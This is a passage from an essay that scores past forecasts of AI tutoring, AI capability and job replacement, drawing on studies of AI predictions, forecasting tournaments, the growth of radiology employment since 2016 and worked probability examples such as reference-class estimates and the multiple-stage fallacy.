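| Anderson, Boyle and Reiser, 1985 | Already feasible | Right for a few narrow subjects | Close, but slower than human tutors | — | — |
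| Corbett, 2001 | Already happening | Right for programming | Not shown | — | — |
| Christensen, Horn and Johnson, 2008 | 2019 | — | — | Wrong | — |
| Ferreira, 2015 | Already built | Wrong | Not shown | — | — |
| Gates, 2023 | 18 months | Largely right | — | — | — |
| Khan, 2023 | No date | Largely right | Not shown in schools | Low so far | — |
| Von Hippel, 2024 (sceptic) | No date | — | Right so far | — | — |
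| Khan, 2024 | 2029 to 2034 | Not yet due | — | — | — |
| Gates, 2025 | 2035 | Not yet due | Not yet due | — | Not yet due |

Forecasters predicted capability better than learning or uptake, although the tutor Suppes described in 1966 arrived half a century late. The last column is almost empty because people who built computer tutors seldom predicted that the tutors would put anyone out of work. So we can learn a lot from the record about whether machines become able to tutor on schedule, but very little about whether predictions of replacement come true.

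### How the sceptics did

Von Hippel made the most precise sceptical forecast. In Education Next in 2024, he set a target gain of a third of a standard deviation, achieved cheaply, at scale and on a broad test. He doubted that schools would reach it just by "setting chatbots loose in the classroom", but thought they might if they combined chatbots with methods from the science of learning.

He has been right so far. The Tennessee programme with Khanmigo fell far short of his target. The Nigerian programme came closer, but it also provided teachers and extra lessons, and the GRE trial tested paid volunteers on the day of their tutoring session.

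Von Hippel was right to doubt the gains in learning, but his other remarks have held up less well. He reported that language models on their own quickly got lost when teaching the Pythagorean theorem. About a year later, expert tutors found almost no factual errors in the messages that Google's model drafted for British pupils. He also thought students might take to chatbot tutors, since many young people already confided in chatbots that simulate therapists, but most students with access to Khanmigo ignored it.

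Ravitch, deBoer and Watters took less risk of being wrong, because they gave no numbers or dates. Baecker called the 1985 tutoring claim absurd, and also called Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines will reach general human intelligence by 2045 absurd. That date is 19 years away, so nobody can yet count the prediction as a failure.

### What so short a record can support

The forecasts in the 13-row table are not fully independent. Anderson and Corbett worked in the same group at Carnegie Mellon. Corbett and Khan both took their target from Bloom's paper, and Suppes and Khan both promised every child a tutor like Aristotle. If the same mistaken idea misled several of these people, their failed forecasts provide little more evidence than one would.

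People also tend to remember the boldest predictions, often inaccurately. Muehlhauser (2016) traced famous AI forecasts back to their sources. One of the most quoted is AI pioneer Herbert Simon's statement that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) lists it among predictions that failed. But Simon went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. He was forecasting a change in how work was divided between people and machines, which is much less extreme than the quotation alone implies.

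Another famous forecast may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Gates's supposed promise that AI would teach children within 18 months is a more recent example of the same problem.

Ordinary researchers were more cautious than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 per cent expected them to take more than 50 years. A history that quotes only Simon and Minsky leaves out the second group, whose forecast still held in 2022.

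Vagueness makes scoring even harder. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it difficult to learn much from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, partly because so many were too imprecise to judge. Khan's 2023 prediction of a personal tutor for every student has no deadline, so it can't be scored as wrong until someone sets one.

### Starting from similar cases

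Reference-class forecasting is a way to use a record like this one. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and takes the share that succeeded as a starting probability, then adjusts it for whatever is different about the new case. Starting from past cases keeps an impressive demonstration from determining the whole estimate.

In the table, Skinner, Suppes in 1966, Anderson's group and Corbett all claimed or implied that software could teach about as well as a human tutor, and none had good evidence at the time. An old rule associated with the mathematician Laplace turns a short record into a probability by adding one to the successes and two to the cases:

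(0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = about 17 per cent

If the four cases amount to only two independent ones, the estimate rises to 25 per cent. Neither figure is very reliable, and the choice of reference class matters more than the arithmetic. A forecaster could just as reasonably use recent predictions about what AI can do, which would point in the opposite direction.

### What studies of AI predictions found

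The best-known study of the older predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each to a single year. The forecasters often disagreed by 50 years. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

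Such a date is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work sound relevant, but the prediction can't be checked until late in their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also checked a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

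Their most quoted finding, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet column they had used described how each person arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by profession:

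| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers of people. Still, the people trying to build human-level AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Similarly, most of the optimists in the tutoring record were building or selling a tutor.

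The paper's explanation of why such forecasts go wrong does not depend on the error. Research on expertise suggests that people judge well when a task repeats, breaks into parts and gives quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but Suppes had to wait decades to learn whether he was right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known predictions in detail and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

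Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI's capabilities. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasts made in 2021 were far too low in predicting the best model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. Forecasters expected 12.7 per cent, and many thought anything above 20 per cent extremely unlikely.

A 2022 forecasting tournament brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

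The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median estimate for carbon captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. So they were not pessimistic about all technology. Perhaps they expected too little from research and too much from construction and sales, but a few questions can't establish that.

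Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a formula that simply continued existing trends. But extending a trend is not reliable everywhere, and Christensen missed badly when he extended one to forecast online courses. A trend in test scores can continue as long as laboratories keep improving their models, while the trend he used could continue only if schools changed what they did with students who already had teachers.

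*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes an exception to the recent pattern. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own 2025 scenario of very rapid progress and found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 per cent of the forecast speed, an estimate they later revised to 75 per cent. Their forecasts were too fast, but a forecaster who expected ordinary progress would have done worse.

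Forecasters give much later dates when asked about jobs than when asked about capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median date for full automation of labour was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap comes from wording, since rephrasing a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, but the researchers evidently expected machines to be capable of every task long before all labour was automated.

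### Radiology since 2016

Radiology is a well-documented test of whether gains in AI capability lead to changes in jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but allowed that it might take ten.

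He was at least partly right about the technology. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds trained radiologists on some kinds of image, and that about three quarters of the 1,400 AI medical devices cleared in the United States by early 2026 were for radiology. But Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that most of the models available in 2025 looked for a single finding in one kind of scan, and that their performance could drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals.

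An earlier generation of software for reading mammograms did well in trials but not in ordinary clinics. In trials during the 1990s, radiologists found more breast cancers with the software's help, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid extra when they used it. By 2010, about 74 percent of American mammograms were read by a computer as well as a person. But in a study of 43 clinics, those using the software did 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. The best tutoring software also did well in small experiments and much less well in large field trials, although schools never used it as widely as clinics used the mammogram software.

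Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists has turned out badly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 per cent over the decade. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, but a student who followed his advice in 2016 would have avoided a profession that is now short of radiologists.

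The number of radiologists is a poor measure of demand on its own, because the number of training places limits how many can enter the profession. Pay should fall if hospitals need radiologists less. Works in Progress puts average pay at $520,000 in 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 35 per cent over that period, so pay rose by about a tenth in real terms. An ageing population pushed demand up, and pay might have risen faster without AI.

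Some of the evidence people cite against Hinton is irrelevant. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts his prediction with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's argument was about the doctors who interpret the images.

Several things kept radiologists in work. Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurer for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. Radiologists also do more than interpret images, which took 36 per cent of their time in a study of three hospitals in 2012. The share is probably higher for a typical radiologist, because the total included meals and procedures that not all radiologists perform.

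Making scans cheaper to read can also increase demand for them. After Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27 per cent more productive with X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT scans. American hospitals made the same change in the early 2000s, and the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Doctors ordered scans they would once have considered too slow to be worthwhile. Demand for tutoring could rise in a similar way, since far more families would like a tutor than can pay for one.

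People disagree about how much of this is due to the limits of the technology and how much to legal protection. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. The article argues that AI is not ready to do so on any meaningful scale. If Katz is right, radiologists' employment could fall quickly once the rules change, and the past ten years would be a poor basis for forecasting the next decade.

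### Software and mathematics

AI has advanced much faster in programming and mathematics than most forecasters expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Todd was more optimistic than most but still expected AI to score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 per cent by September. On a programming test, Todd forecast 23 per cent by the end of 2026, and models reached 53 per cent a year before that date.

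In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. A sceptic who expected little of computer tutors could have been right for decades, but the same habit in mathematics produced a median forecast that was about 28 years too late.

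Machines can check this work, which is probably part of the explanation. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, and it can run a program against a set of tests. Developers can therefore have a model attempt millions of problems and train it on the attempts that succeed. Customers can also trust a checked proof without trusting the model that wrote it. The case is less clear for software, because a program can pass all its tests and still not do what the customer wanted.

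Tutoring has no such check. A tutor tries to change what a student knows, and measuring that change takes a student, a test and preferably a wait of several weeks. Cordillera's developers needed records of real students' learning before they could train the physics tutor when to explain and when to ask.

We cannot infer what will happen to mathematicians or programmers from fast progress in mathematics. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment by now, and that none has appeared in the economy as a whole. Economy-wide figures could still hide losses in particular occupations.

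### Features that might predict replacement

The next table adds content moderation, in which people or software decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Works in Progress reports that machines make 94 per cent of these decisions on Facebook and 98 per cent on Instagram. The table's entries are rough judgements.

| Work | Checking the output | Effort needed from the client | Liability for mistakes | Who pays |
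|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Cheap to sample, and mistakes are reversible | None | Usually low for a single post | The platform, which keeps any savings |
| Mathematical proof | Fast, if the proof is formal | None | Low | Mostly universities, which also pay for teaching |
| Software | Partly automatic | Some, to explain what is needed | Varies widely | The employer or customer |
| Radiology | Slow, often needing follow-up | Little | High | Insurers, often only for a physician's reading |
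| Tutoring | Slow, needing a later test | A great deal | Low for a poor hint, higher for a child's safety | Parents or schools, while the student does the work |

AI seems to become capable faster in jobs where its output is easy to check. Whether employers then do without people probably depends more on liability and payment than on how easily the work can be checked. For example, a hospital gains little from a program that reads scans accurately if the insurer won't pay for its readings.

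A company can sometimes solve the problem of liability by accepting liability itself. IDx-DR is a program that checks people with diabetes for eye damage, and its maker compensates clinics if the program makes a mistake during approved use. IDx-DR is one of the few programs cleared to make a diagnosis without a doctor, but only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with the condition, and it must reject blurred photographs.

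Tutoring is unusual because its success depends on the client's effort. Software can read a scan without any effort from the patient, but students have to learn algebra themselves. By this reasoning, physiotherapy and diet advice should resemble tutoring more than radiology does, since patients have to do the exercises or change what they eat. Legal drafting should be less like tutoring, because the client mainly wants the document.

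This list of features fits the five kinds of work partly because it is based on them. Moderation is also an imperfect example of replacement, because platforms handle so many posts that they might never have hired people to judge most of them.

### Illustration 1: from a pilot to a whole school

Suppose that a pilot finds an effect of 1.0 standard deviation on a narrow test. Education Next cites Kraft's finding that educational programmes have about twice as large an effect on narrow tests as on broad ones, so a forecaster might halve the figure. If students who don't use the program gain nothing, the average effect across the school depends on uptake:

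- 5 per cent uptake: 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025
- 50 per cent uptake: 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25

The first result would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 51st, and the second would move them to the 60th. The software is the same in both cases, but only the second result would compare well with large human tutoring programmes.

Halving may be too small a reduction. In Kulik and Fletcher's review, the effect of intelligent tutoring systems on standardised tests was less than a fifth of their effect on local tests. With that reduction, the effect would be only about 0.09 even at 50 per cent uptake. Light users might gain something too, which would raise all these figures.

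A hospital could do a similar calculation for a program that reads scans. It would start with the program's accuracy in the developer's trial, then adjust for the drop in accuracy on the hospital's own images and for the share of scans the program can handle.

### Illustration 2: four claims in a row

A forecaster wants the probability that AI will be able to tutor a subject, teach it as well as human tutors do, win regular use from students and then replace a substantial share of paid tutoring. The numbers here are invented. Each one assumes that everything before it has already happened:

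- capability: 0.9
- equal learning, given capability: 0.5
- wide uptake, given both: 0.4
- substitution, given all three: 0.3

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.054, or about 5 per cent

Someone can think it very likely that AI will be able to tutor and still consider this whole sequence unlikely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls the usual misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate. Silver put Trump's chance at 2 per cent, which is roughly what a 50 per cent chance at each stage would give. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. A 50 per cent chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent, according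 to *Multiple stage fallacy*. Trump won the nomination.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid, but the right probabilities are hard to choose. *Multiple Stage Fallacy? (2016)* quotes Yudkowsky's main complaint, that people judge the later stages by what they believe today, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has succeeded. Trump's survival through four stages was evidence that Silver had underestimated his support, and so that he was also more likely to survive the last two.

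The same criticism applies to the tutoring chain. If students in ordinary schools had learned as much from AI as from people and had used it willingly for years, the AI would probably be much better at holding their attention than Khanmigo is now. Schools would also have more reason to stop paying human tutors. A forecaster who imagined that world might raise each of the last three probabilities to 0.6, giving 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 19 per cent.

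The chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. Schools could switch to weaker software because it is cheap, and Chegg lost customers to chatbots although no one had shown that students learned as much from the chatbots. The 5 per cent is the probability that all four things happen, so substitution alone is at least that likely and could be much more likely.

### Two readings of the record

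One reading of the record is that forecasters should expect slower change. Generations of inventors assumed that a technology that worked in a demonstration would change schools. When capable chatbots arrived, the gains in ordinary schools were small and most students did not use the tutors much. In radiology, too, the software was impressive, but the profession kept growing. Someone who hears that AI will replace accountants or therapists in five years could reasonably expect the software to come before any large loss of jobs, perhaps long before.

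The other reading is that the failures of narrow software are weak evidence about more general systems. Suppes's drills and the LISP tutor each did one narrow job, whereas the models behind the GRE tutors could also write programs or summarise a contract. People have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, according to Chicago Booth Review. A system that can also plan lessons, notice absences and write to parents might take over the parts of a tutor's job that earlier software left to people.

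The second reading is convincing about AI capability. The main obstacles in 1966 were getting computers to understand language and writing the teaching material. Language models have largely overcome the first obstacle and made the material much cheaper to write. Anyone who used the old record to predict slow AI progress in mathematics after 2021 would have been badly wrong.

It is weaker on uptake, because Khanmigo already ran on a general model and most students still ignored it. A more capable system might do better at getting reluctant students to work, but no long trial has shown this. A more general model also does not change who is liable for a missed tumour.

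Recent AI benchmarks are the better guide to what software will be able to do, while field trials and the history of radiology are better guides to whether people will use it and whether employers can do without staff. In radiology, a forecaster would therefore expect the software to keep improving quickly, but would not expect many job losses until Medicare pays for scans that no physician has read.
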